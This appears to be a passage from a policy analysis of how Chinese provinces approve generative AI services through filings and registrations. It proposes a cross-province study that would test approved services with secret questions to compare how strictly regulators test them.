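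Even the timing is unreliable, because provinces announce approvals in batches, so a sudden increase may only mean that a province has updated its list. Beijing had 246 registrations on 18 September, according to 界面新闻's *北京市新增51款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), and added 106 in its 19 November announcement. Guangdong announced three new filings on 11 November and another 36 less than two weeks later, as 第一财经's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports.

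The mix also differs between provinces. Guangdong has fewer than half as many registrations as filings, while Beijing has slightly more registrations than filings. Guangdong's office might be stricter with registrations or send more borderline products through the full filing, or the province's companies might more often build their own models. Sabio's example of a borderline product is an application that looks up information in a company's documents before a filed model writes the answer. Whether a registration is enough can depend on how the documents and safety controls affect the answers, so the company should ask its local CAC.

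Above all, the two groups carry different risks. A registered application uses a model that already has a filing, so it should give fewer bad answers even if the local office barely tests it. But some registered applications work in sensitive fields. Those Sabio lists from May and June 2026 include an insurance assistant and an application from a provincial hospital of traditional Chinese medicine in Gansu. A wrong answer from either could do more harm than a general chatbot's mistake in a task like writing a poem.

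The Gansu application also shows a conflict of interest that is separate from growth. A provincial public hospital built it, and the province's internet regulator approved it. Beijing's citizen hotline, a city service, is also registered. In provinces with few AI companies, government bodies can submit a large share of the applications. Trivium China found state-affiliated owners behind four of Jilin's seven entries and three of Inner Mongolia's five. A tester there may have to judge the work of another part of the same government, with very little experience testing other applications.

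A fairer comparison would use products that are nearly the same but fall under different procedures. Suppose two companies build legal assistants on the same filed model. One fine-tunes the model slightly and needs a filing, while the other adds instructions and legal documents and needs only a registration. If the registered assistants in many such pairs gave more bad answers, the lack of central review would be a plausible cause. Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, so researchers would also have to test the original model and compare each product with it.

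### A study that could answer the question

The most direct way to compare provinces is to put the same hidden questions to approved services from many of them. Trivium China and Qian have already published downloadable registry data that would help with this. Trivium China's spreadsheet includes each entry's province, approval date and owner. Neither tested how the services answer. CAISI and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested answers but did not set out to compare provinces.

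A study could test 20 filed services and 20 registered applications from each of ten provinces, 400 in total. Researchers would write roughly 300 new questions on politics, privacy, discrimination, medical advice, fraud and cyberattacks, and keep them secret. Some would resemble the examples in the national standard, and others would raise the same risks in unfamiliar ways. Testers would follow up on refusals in the same way for every service, and graders wouldn't know which province had approved each one.

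The hardest part would be separating the effects of strict testing from those of good developers. Registered applications make this easier because they have to display the name of the model they use. Researchers could find applications from several provinces that use the same model, put the questions to both the applications and the model itself, and see what each application had added or removed. They could also compare filed services that companies had fine-tuned from the same model.

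With 20 services per province, the study could detect only fairly large differences between provinces. If services in the same province typically differ by four percentage points in their rate of bad answers, the gap between two provinces' averages would have to be about 2.5 points to be distinguishable from chance.

The researchers would then compare the results with local rewards, the number of applications per tester, and how long the province's leader had been in office when each service was approved. They would need the central CAC's help to learn the number of testers and of rejected applications. The main explanations predict different results:

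| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Local rewards make tests lenient | More bad answers from services approved after a reward began, compared with provinces where nothing changed |
| Testers lack time or practice | More bad answers where each tester handles many applications, or where the office sees very few |
| Leaders relax late in their term | More bad answers from services approved in a leader's later years |
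| Testers concentrate on what Beijing notices | Good answers on politics everywhere, but bad ones on privacy and medical advice in some provinces |
| Testers fear blame | Few bad answers, but many refusals of harmless questions |
| Central review corrects weak tests | Provinces differ on registrations but hardly at all on filings |

Several of these could be true at once. Rich provinces also tend to offer larger rewards and have better developers and more experienced testers, so a simple comparison between ten provinces could easily mislead. Comparing the same province before and after its rewards change would be more convincing. Chongqing, for example, introduced its reward for first filings in December 2025, but it may have too few filings to give a reliable result on its own.

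Such a comparison is difficult to make afterwards because developers update their models. A service approved in 2024 may now run a completely different model, so researchers can learn little from its answers about the test it passed. They would have to test each service within a few weeks of its approval, and continue for several years so that the results cover changes in rewards and leaders. For older approvals, they could test models that the developer released for download, which stay the same but may differ from the version the province tested.

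Researchers outside the government could do much of this with ordinary accounts. The political questions would be a problem because providers have to restrict users who repeatedly try to produce banned content, and a researcher in China could get into trouble for asking. A study limited to privacy, discrimination and medical advice would be safer and would still cover the subjects on which provinces are most likely to differ. It couldn't show whether the same office tested political content more strictly, so the central CAC would have to add the political questions.
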